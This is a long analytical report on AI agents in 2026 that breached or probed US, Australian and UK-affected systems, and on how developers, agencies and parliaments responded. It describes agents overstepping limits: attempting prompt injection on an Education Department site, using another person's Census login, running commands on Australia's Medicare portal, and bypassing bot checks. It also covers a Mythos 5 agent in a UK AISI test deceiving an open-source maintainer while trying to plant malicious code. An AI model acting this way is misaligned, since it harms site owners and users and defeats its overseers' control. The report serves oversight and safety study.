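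One of these websites was urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web address and checks it for threats. Another was Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request and keeps copies. Both leave public records of what someone asked for and when. An earlier report, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), drew on about 30,000 urlquery scans that may have come from agents. On 6 March, an agent seeking Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. In May, agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and Data USA, a private site that republishes government statistics. The researchers saw no sign that either attempt succeeded.

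Such records are good evidence that somebody sent a particular request at a particular time, but weaker evidence of who sent it. In the Education Department case, more than 10,000 requests contained a tag beginning with "oai", and nearly all of those fitted a question about school counsellors and racial bullying in four southern states. The question comes from DeepSearchQA, a test of web research that Google published, which suggests that nobody had told the agents to hack anything. OpenAI is the most likely source, given the tag, the task and the resemblance to activity it had already admitted, but the evidence is circumstantial because any developer can run a public test and anyone can add "oai" to a request.

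OpenAI's agent logs could settle the matter, since they should show which model sent the request, what task it had, and what it wrote to itself before trying the injection. The archive preserved the request's exact text and time, so this should be one of the easier incidents for OpenAI to look up. Sam Altman said on 25 September that the company had to search huge amounts of data and was prioritizing the most severe cases, which may explain why it had no answer yet.

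The logs would also include attempts that left no public trace. Anyone with a urlquery account can keep scans private, and on 14 June agents created a disposable email address and tried to register a urlquery account, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026). Transluce therefore cannot rule out successful attempts that it did not see.

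### Other websites, and other developers

Transluce found agents using what it called aggressive tactics on many more government sites, including the White House's. It could not trace all of this activity to OpenAI.

| Website | What happened | Whose agents |
|---|---|---|
| City of Chicago | Agents obtained public information | OpenAI's, as it told the city |
| Justice Department, Navy, Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Suspicious activity short of hacking | Not established |
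| State agencies in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York | Unintended uses of the sites, some against their rules | Not clearly OpenAI's in every case |
| Library and Archives Canada | 899 requests, of which 13 carried attacks that apparently failed | Not established |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Attempts to register and to get past checks for bots, with no known success | Models from other developers: MiniMax, GLM and Grok |

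The last row comes from a volunteer's post of 14 October, listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*. It is a reason not to assume that every odd request came from OpenAI's models, because other companies' models will also try to get around a website's restrictions when looking for an answer.

Other independent researchers found evidence on Vanderbilt University's public page of web traffic statistics. Agents had requested one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Fortune (2026) reports that, in doing so, they exposed their queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key in a log that anyone could read.

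On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving Transluce and three other groups some access to internal material such as training data and monitoring systems. The access could eventually let Transluce compare public traces with OpenAI's records, though the first assessments focus on models in training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The agreement also makes Transluce more dependent on OpenAI's goodwill, which it did not need when it read a Portuguese archive.

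### Why the agencies raised no alarm

No agency is known to have reported any of this before OpenAI or Transluce did. On 25 September, Transluce told the Education Department about the attempted hack, which had happened a hundred days earlier. OpenAI said it had notified the agencies in recent weeks.

This is not evidence of poor monitoring by the SEC. Companies, journalists and search engines copy its public pages all the time, and an agent reading them would look much the same. Staff could not have seen from their own records that the text later appeared on a forum.

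The Census Bureau would also have found it hard to notice. Its system received valid login details and a request for data their owner was allowed to see. The bureau might have detected a sudden change in how much the account was downloading, or from where, but if the agent made only a few requests, there may have been nothing unusual to detect. The owner had a better chance of noticing, and the bureau could have searched the web for exposed login details and cancelled them.

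The Education Department had more evidence to work with. Its site received more than 200,000 requests in a day, an average of over two per second, through a foreign web archive. A limit on requests from one source might have stopped most of them. The injection was less remarkable, because automated scanners constantly try the same thing on public websites and staff can't investigate every failed attempt. The department may have noticed the traffic in June and decided that it did not matter. Its statement that the site suffered no impact doesn't show whether staff noticed the traffic and assessed it. That would distinguish a reasonable decision from a failure to monitor.

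The press quoted replies from the agencies but none from CISA or an inspector general, the independent watchdog inside each agency. CISA could have helped by comparing traffic across agencies, since a burst of requests through the same archive to several federal sites looks more suspicious than a burst to one.

In August, former officials warned that autonomous agents might break into government systems unintentionally (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The attempt on the Education Department had happened about two months earlier. The warning came soon after the Hugging Face attack and gave agencies good reason to review their traffic from that summer, but their published replies don't make clear whether any of them did so before hearing from OpenAI or Transluce.

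### Whether it was a breach

OpenAI said none of these incidents amounted to a breach. Mint's headline is *OpenAI agents hacked US government websites*, but the article describes the misbehaviour as apparently "aggressive web browsing". Elliott and Huo (2026) write in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* that the agents accessed the websites "in unauthorized ways".

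At the SEC, agents read pages that were open to everyone, so "hacked" is too strong. The Education Department case was an attempted hack that failed, so OpenAI can fairly say there was no breach there either. The Census case is harder because the agent used someone else's login details, which exist to control who uses a service. OpenAI argues that the data were public, so nobody lost a secret. But an agent that uses someone else's login to get public statistics might do the same to get private data.

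OpenAI's reassuring tone doesn't quite match how it classified the behaviour. MeriTalk reports that the company listed using exposed credentials as misaligned behaviour, alongside bypassing access controls and injecting commands. Elsewhere, OpenAI distinguished using exposed credentials at the single-account level from the "platform-level compromise" at Hugging Face. That distinction is a sensible way to rank severity, but it doesn't make the smaller intrusion authorised.

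In a similar case, agents scanned a UN trade and development database more than 16,000 times between April and June. A researcher thought the agents were very probably OpenAI's, though the company had not confirmed it. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* reports that this did not count as a hack because the keys and the data were both public. Leaving a key exposed is careless, but that carelessness is a poor reason to conclude that a stranger may use it.

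### What the label decides

Federal rules distinguish a "breach" from an "incident." White House guidance to agencies defines a breach as someone losing control of personal information or seeing it without authorization. By that definition, OpenAI is right that there was no breach, and the agencies had nobody to warn about exposed personal data.

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, an incident is broader than a breach. It includes a violation of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules, even if the intruder takes nothing. Agencies must notify CISA's incident centre of any incident. The Census login and the Education Department injection could both plausibly qualify, so the agencies may have had something to report even if there was no breach.

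Agencies must notify Congress unprompted only of a "major incident", within seven days of having good reason to think one has occurred. A major incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to interests such as national security or the economy, or a very large breach of personal information. All three cases fall well short of this definition, so an agency could follow the rules and never tell a committee about them.

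Investigators have more freedom. The FBI can look into unauthorised access or attempted access whatever the company calls the incident, even if intent would be hard to prove. Inspectors general already evaluate their agencies' information security every year and could include these cases even if no one has called them breaches.

The label also affects how quickly OpenAI tells the public. In early September, the company said it had followed an established procedure for security incidents in handling the Hugging Face attack, but had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in publications, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Later that month it introduced a framework for disclosing misalignment. OpenAI is to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, but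 complex cases can take longer, especially if they involve third parties, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. An incident on a government website always involves a third party, so it may well fall into the slowest category. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that it was internal and voluntary, in NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

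### The response in Congress

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incidents the day after Senator Blumenthal's deadline for a list of its agents' escapes. The company had begun notifying the agencies by that deadline, so a full reply should have included at least the Census login.

The Senate subcommittee's hearing on 30 September came at a good time to discuss the subject, but none of its five witnesses came from the agencies, so nobody there could describe what the Education Department's staff had seen in June. The first reports by the Associated Press and MeriTalk mention no plan for a separate hearing on the websites, but they appeared within days of the disclosure, so they are weak evidence of what committees did in the following two months.

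Responsibility in Congress is also split among committees. The Senate Banking Committee oversees the SEC, other committees oversee the Education Department, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can claim jurisdiction over the census. That last committee also handles cybersecurity across federal agencies, so it is the natural one to call all three agencies together with CISA. It could begin without OpenAI's cooperation because the agencies have their own server records. Its staff could request the records of the June traffic and find out whether anyone noticed it and whether the agencies reported anything to CISA after OpenAI contacted them.

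## The Medicare portal breach and the Australian Parliament

On 19 June 2026, two days after an agent tried and failed to hack the US Education Department's database, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. As far as anyone has found, it saw no patient records. The case is worth studying because the public record is detailed enough to work out fairly precisely how long OpenAI and the government each took to act. That record includes testimony from a senior OpenAI executive, government agencies' reviews of what went wrong, and almost 100 pages of officials' emails and text messages obtained by a senator.

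### How the agent got in

OpenAI was running an internal test in which the agent had to research public medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the officials' messages, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal body that compiles health statistics. Around four or five in the morning, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregated figures. Services Australia, which administers Medicare and welfare payments, runs the portal.

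When the portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent went on to "scale the fence", as Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles put it in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had found a way to send instructions through the public part of the site and make the server carry them out, without an account or password. The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted data, seen any credentials or left itself a way to return.

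Marles called the impact "relatively minor", which is fair if one counts only the data, but the access was more worrying. An intruder who can run commands and save files on a server may be able to alter the published figures or attack other machines from there. The portal was separate from Medicare's main systems, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it until Services Australia began repairs in September. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, has asked for the old portal's data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected site.

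Albanese said OpenAI's agent might also have interacted with three other websites, belonging to the Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal", which somewhat understated the concern about the Institute, where the agent had sought non-public data. By early October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

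### Ninety-seven days

| Australian date, 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email and start assessing it | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
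| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Some reports date the break-in to 18 June, because it was still the previous day in the United States.

Nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI had the agent logs but found the incident only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when it reviewed what it described as billions of past test and training runs. Services Australia, which had the server, apparently saw nothing unusual. Albanese said the government's investigation would look into why its systems had missed the breach.

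OpenAI was responsible for the next 29 days, when it knew about the break-in but had not told the victim. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It's reasonable to check a finding before alarming a foreign government, but a month is a long time to leave someone else's server open to attack. Once OpenAI knew how the agent had got in, it could have told Services Australia about the weakness and explained the rest later.

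OpenAI also had more direct contacts in Canberra than a public inbox. In May 2025 a consultant asked for a meeting on behalf of the company's chief strategy officer, and an official replied that he and a colleague would like to meet "Jason", according to emails released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. A release from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) shows that an OpenAI employee emailed officials that August about the announcement of the company's new Australian office. Marles met Sam Altman about a week before the notification, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which the site compiled from other outlets' reports, partly with AI. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach when they met, but his company had known for about three weeks.

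A few days before Services Australia got its email, OpenAI said publicly that its practices for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that nobody intended, "need to expand". The statement followed a Reuters report on a different incident in early September. OpenAI also said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

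The government took the remaining 14 days. Its delay at the start was partly excusable, because OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public can report security problems. OpenAI's own agent had exploited the weakness, so the company might have been expected to telephone someone rather than use a channel suited to a stranger who had stumbled on the problem.

Even so, staff did not find the email for more than 35 hours. Services Australia said they found it in a "daily sweep" of the inbox, but a daily check should have found it sooner. Staff began assessing the email on Friday afternoon and did not start testing whether the vulnerability was real until Monday, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that AI had cut the usual time between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it from about two and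 a half years to about ten hours. By that estimate, a hostile hacker with the same information could have been inside the portal well before anyone at Services Australia opened the email.

IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes a report by the national auditor, which found that between July 2019 and June 2025 Services Australia processed only 27 percent of confirmed data breaches within the required time. Those were breaches of personal information, which staff handle under different rules, so the figure is weak evidence about the security team that dealt with OpenAI's email. It does suggest that slow incident handling was a familiar problem at the agency.

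The agency then took four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Australian Signals Directorate, according to HeadTopics. If those four days began when staff found the email, the Directorate learned of the breach on 15 September, the day Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it roughly four days after the Directorate did, even though an incident involving a stray AI agent seems to be the kind the Institute exists to understand.

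Five more days passed before Albanese told the public. The government could reasonably use some of that time to secure the portal and check other systems. The officials' messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

Albanese announced the incident 43 days after OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI was responsible for about two-thirds of that time and the government for the rest. Albanese was right that the company took "way too long". His agencies were quicker, but they were dealing with a known vulnerability in a government server and did not have to work out whose agent had exploited it.

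### Jason Kwon before the committee

Australia's Parliament already had a committee that could take up the matter. Both chambers had voted on 20 August to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with a broad brief covering the economy, security and existing law. Its 12 members came from Labor, the Liberals and the independents, and Labor's Jo Briskey chaired it. On 6 October it began four days of hearings in Sydney and Melbourne, less than two weeks after the public learned of the breach.

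Altman declined to appear, as he had for the US Senate hearing a week earlier. This time OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in his place, and he flew in from the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* took Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but noted that Altman would have attracted more attention. A separate Australian Senate inquiry into AI and data centres had written to Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asking them to appear at a hearing on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026). The inquiry's chair, the Greens senator Sarah Hanson-Young, said there were "serious questions for Sam Altman to answer".

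Kwon apologised at the start, accepting that OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had held back because it wanted to understand more of the facts. A member asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. "People were thinking about this as a technical situation", Kwon replied, so they had looked for technical staff to contact, though he agreed that this was "not good enough", KBC reported. His explanation is believable, because an engineer who finds a security flaw in a website normally writes to the security team. But it explains only whom OpenAI emailed, and the larger failure was waiting a month to send the email.

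Kwon also said that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated", and agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to Services Australia. The second admission was probably the most important of the day. OpenAI could not know everything the agency might have found later, but nobody has produced evidence that the agency was about to find anything. If simple break-ins by agents can go unnoticed for months, a government has to rely on developers to report them, at least until its own monitoring improves. Kwon also gave Australian organisations the sensible advice to spend more on protecting their websites.

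Anthropic's witnesses appeared by video link. Dave Orr, the company's head of safeguards, said it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" after the Hugging Face attack and had found no case in which its models entered an Australian government system without authorisation. He said Anthropic would tell the authorities about any such incident "within a matter of days, or sooner", which the Straits Times took as a dig at OpenAI. Nobody outside Anthropic could check his evidence. The committee had no logs to compare it with, and an agency that had missed OpenAI's agent might have missed one of Anthropic's too.

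Executives from Microsoft and Google also attended, and much of the week went to other subjects. Arts and media organisations opposed the looser copyright laws that AI companies wanted. Towards the end of Kwon's session, the opposition MP Andrew Hastie gave Kwon, who had come to explain the breach, 60 seconds to persuade Australian parents and workers of the benefits of AI. Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change.

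### Searching 50 petabytes

OpenAI described its search for other incidents in more detail than it had for the US Congress. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The data came to about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have its models read it, according to Information Age. The work used about 7,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The spending works out to roughly US$3 an hour per chip, so it probably covers little besides computing.

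Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had found no incidents on Australian websites beyond those already public, but promised that it would disclose any it found later. This caution was wise, because there are too many logs for people to read and the models OpenAI uses to search them may miss incidents. The model that searched the Hugging Face logs also made mistakes. By the time of Kwon's testimony, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about its agents' misbehaviour, up from the "dozens" it had mentioned in September.

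Kwon also described two changes at OpenAI. It will notify an affected organisation immediately, even if it doesn't yet fully understand what happened. He gave no deadline, so a later committee would find it hard to say that OpenAI had broken this commitment. OpenAI also now monitors models in real time during training and testing, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. Kwon said that the week before, this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is much shorter than the earlier delay of 83 days, but the alarm did not stop an agent from getting into another Australian website more than two months after the Hugging Face attack.

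OpenAI was also setting up a taskforce in Australia on managing the risks of more capable AI. Kwon said the share of the company's computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased", to a "low double-digit percentage". He gave no earlier figure, and improving alignment could include much of the ordinary work of making models follow instructions.

Some of the most striking material was already public. OpenAI had apologised to Australians in a blog post the week before and had published the cost and size of its log review at the same time. Albanese had already announced the dates of the breach and the notification. The hearing seems to have added Kwon's admission about detection, his account of why staff chose a technical inbox, the computing share, the New South Wales example and Anthropic's statement that it had found nothing. Both companies also said on the record that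 they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents. They acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion, as Reuters later reported.

### What the review found

When Albanese disclosed the breach, he also announced a taskforce and an urgent review of how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. The Australian Signals Directorate was helping with a forensic investigation of the portal. The review produced 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November.

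The review covered the government's conduct as well as that of the companies, which had been the focus of the Sydney hearing. It led to the disclosure that Services Australia had taken four days to investigate the breach and report it to the Signals Directorate. According to HeadTopics, the review's recommendations include clearer rules on when agencies must escalate an incident, better staff training in AI and cyber security, and fewer government systems connected to the internet without good reason. Home Affairs has since ordered a stocktake of systems across the government by March 2027 to find configuration weaknesses that an AI agent could exploit, iTnews reported.

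But agencies of the same government carried out the review, and the public could not read the review itself when the recommendations came out. Cabinet had approved the plans only that morning, and journalists at Albanese's press conference had to question him before they could study the details. Without the evidence behind the recommendations, readers could not tell, for instance, whether the review had established why the portal's defences raised no alarm in June.

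### The police's written answer

After the breach became public, Marles said it "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken". Albanese said the taskforce would consider whether to refer the matter to the police, and that "there will obviously be legal consequences". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thought Australia should prosecute OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*.

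The committee reportedly got a plainer answer in a written reply to a question on notice, the Australian equivalent of an American question for the record. The Australian Federal Police reportedly said that no investigation had begun because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics is the only source for this, which calls for some caution, but the claim is specific and would be easy to correct. If it is accurate, ministers had condemned the hack for weeks without anyone in government making the report that would normally start an investigation. Services Australia was the obvious body to make that report, and its spokesperson had refused to say whether it would.

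HeadTopics also says that the agent broke no current law. The police did not go that far. They never opened an investigation, so they have not cleared anyone. But the law does look difficult to apply. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer who spoke to Information Age, pointed to the federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. He explained that an AI agent is not a legal person and can't have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of the company that deployed it. That would be very hard if the company neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. OpenAI is not expected to face any legal consequences over the portal.

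### The messages tabled in November

On 23 November Gallagher tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament, after a request from Western Australian senator Fatima Payman. Most of the precise times in the timeline above come from these messages, including when OpenAI's email arrived and when somebody opened it.

Kwon could tell the committee when OpenAI had sent the email, but he could not have known how long it sat unread or which officials heard about it next. The messages also contain OpenAI's technical description of the break-in, which gives a clearer idea of how far the agent got. In September the company had told the press only that its models "took actions we did not intend" and had accessed aggregate statistics and file names. In the email it admitted that its agent had made a government server carry out instructions and had created a file there.

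In September Albanese had directed his anger mainly at OpenAI's delay and its choice of inbox, and both complaints were fair. But the messages also showed that his own office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI reported it, and he could hardly blame the company for all nine days.

The messages came from the government's files, so they reveal much less about OpenAI. They include what the company sent to the government, but they don't show what its staff said to each other between 12 August and 10 September, or who decided to keep investigating before telling anyone. Only OpenAI has those records, and a committee would have to ask for them to understand the longest avoidable delay in the case.

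### The planned AI safety regulator

Albanese's 10 November announcement went well beyond Medicare. The government proposes to include mandatory safety and security duties in its planned AI standards and create a regulator to enforce them. Every frontier developer that wants to operate in Australia would have to identify and manage the serious risks of its models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, allow independent evaluation, and quickly disclose incidents in which a model behaves in unintended ways. The regulator would draw on the AI Safety Institute for technical advice and could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

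The duty to report bears most directly on this case. Under it, OpenAI could no longer have chosen when to tell Services Australia. Companies that report promptly would probably get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. This is sensible, because a developer that expects a fine whenever it reports an incident has a reason to delay by prolonging its investigation. The rule's value depends heavily on how long companies would have to report, which the government hadn't said. A deadline that started only after a company finished investigating would have changed little in this case.

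The government will also consider new criminal offences for the worst cases, including one for failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded". The offence would avoid the difficulty Hattie described, because a prosecutor could presumably focus on the company's precautions instead of having to prove that it intended its agent to break in.

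The proposal would still leave gaps. The duties would cover companies that wish to operate in Australia, but an agent can reach an Australian website from anywhere, and a developer with no Australian business would have less reason to comply. The published outline also provides for independent evaluation of models before an incident, but not for access to agent logs afterwards.

The government also has mixed interests, because it wants the AI companies to invest in Australia. Several of its cyber security agencies have argued for letting frontier developers train models there, because this would give the government "access and influence" over leading systems. That may well be good for security, but it could make officials reluctant to antagonise the companies the new regulator would oversee.

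### What the hearing may have changed

Most of the government's plan was under way before Kwon arrived in Sydney, so its promise of a regulator, five weeks after OpenAI apologised on 6 October, was not simply a result of the committee's work. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing, reported on 24 August that the government had announced a new Office of AI and mandatory national standards, and expected to bring legislation to Parliament early in 2027. By then OpenAI had known about the breach for about two weeks, but the government had not heard of it. The breach did not prompt the committee either, which began as an opposition initiative that the government agreed to back, as *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) said on the day of the vote.

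The breach probably changed the content of the plan. In August Albanese had not said who the standards would apply to, and the law firm could only guess that they would cover AI companies and data centre builders. By November the plan included a safety regulator, a duty to report incidents and a possible new crime. The most direct link between the breach and these additions is the taskforce and the review, which Albanese announced twelve days before the hearing. The review's recommendations might well have been much the same if Kwon had not attended the hearing.

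The stronger argument for the hearing is that it helped build support for the plan. Mandatory reporting is easier to legislate when the two companies it would affect most have told Parliament they would welcome it. Kwon and Orr endorsed it in public, and Reuters repeated their endorsement when it reported the government's decision. They didn't have to give up much, since nobody had yet proposed a deadline or a penalty, and OpenAI could hardly argue against mandatory reporting when it had sent its own late email less than four weeks earlier. But if either company later lobbies to weaken the duty, members can quote its testimony back to it. The opposition also welcomed the November announcement, though it wanted the rules to leave room for innovation, and having both main parties on the committee may have made that agreement easier to reach.

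The full review and the bill may provide better evidence of how much credit the committee deserves. It will deserve more if the review relies on Kwon's testimony, or if the bill contains something that a member or witness first suggested in Sydney. The length of the reporting deadline would be worth checking. A company that calls a short deadline impractical will have to explain why OpenAI could warn New South Wales within 48 hours.

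## A British government test that reached the live internet

In late July 2026, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute ran the agents itself, so it had the kind of logs that outsiders had to request from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. It told the public a week after it noticed the incident. But it can test only the models that American companies agree to share, and in September it failed to get access to one of the most powerful.

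### The July test

The institute was comparing two simulated networks it uses to measure how well models can hack. Seven models attempted the challenge in a total of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Staff had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, so unlike OpenAI's agents, these did not have to escape from anything.

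Afterwards, staff found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that about one in five of the Mythos 5 runs went wrong. This rate is a poor guide to how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because customers do not get it in this configuration. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended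 on people being alert.

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Staff had not specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had less excuse than most for being slow, because its own tests, published in May, had found that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every five months. Narayan (2026) later reminded Parliament of this finding in *Artificial intelligence update*. OpenAI had also announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test. The institute's agents began misbehaving four days later, which left too little time to redesign the test but enough to postpone it.

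### Who found out, and who was told

On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and the institute had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

Those affected included the project's maintainer, other GitHub users, and GitHub itself, which hosts the project. Before publishing its account on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties, which it did not name. GitHub therefore heard within a week of the discovery, whereas OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare portal.

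Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly". That account fits the last hour but leaves out the previous three days, and the maintainer, not AISI, stopped the worst attempt.

The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening internet access controls and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the institute had also scanned about 40,000 earlier evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour. In August it was discussing an independent review with METR, the group that helped examine the Hugging Face logs. Such a review would be valuable because the institute was otherwise investigating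 its own mistake.

### What direct testing can show

Because the institute had its own records of the incident, it could investigate why the model had acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour to a lesser degree.

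These findings make it harder for developers to argue that an agent meant no harm because it thought everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. When it restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the original transcript, the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). That rate is much higher than the one in five runs that went wrong in July because it covers only replays from that point. Kumari calls the two analyses a joint review, but AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's as independent. Having two analyses is an advantage over the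 2025 espionage case, in which the public had only Anthropic's interpretation of its own logs.

Direct testing also lets a government compare several companies' models under the same conditions and see the runs in which nothing happens, whereas company reports tend to concentrate on incidents. A government tester can also draw on national security expertise, which AISI named as an advantage in 2024.

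But the institute tests models that developers choose to hand over, usually close to release. This testing does not show it the developers' training runs or how their own staff use the models. OpenAI used an internal research model for most of the Hugging Face attack, and some of its agents' visits to US government websites happened during training. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent either. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their systems.

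### The voluntary agreements

The institute gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. As a trusted partner, it can also have the developers' safety filters turned off. It tells companies about the problems it finds, and they try to fix them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May that one of the institute's teams had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

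The institute can publish its results quickly. In April it released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. Ministers then cited the tests in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), warning that the model was substantially better at attacking computer systems. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been able to test both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

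Little is public about the detailed terms, such as how long the institute gets with a model or whether a company can ask it to leave something out. After the July incident, the institute named both companies' models and published extracts from the agents' reasoning, which suggests that it is fairly free to decide what to publish. The METR and Redwood investigators had to accept tighter limits at OpenAI.

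Ministers are a more obvious constraint on what the institute publishes. It is part of a government department, so they presumably have the final say. In October its website still listed it under the science ministry, although Narayan was by then working from the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The institute also works closely with the intelligence agencies on new threats. Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a Commons committee that he had changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" to reflect its focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Its roughly 100 staff include people from the intelligence agencies, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helped it strengthen its testing after July. These links give it expertise that a university laboratory would struggle to match, but they also mean some of its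 work will stay secret.

### The model that did not arrive

In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, admitted to MPs that Anthropic had not given it Mythos 5.1, the latest version. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. De Zoete stressed that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

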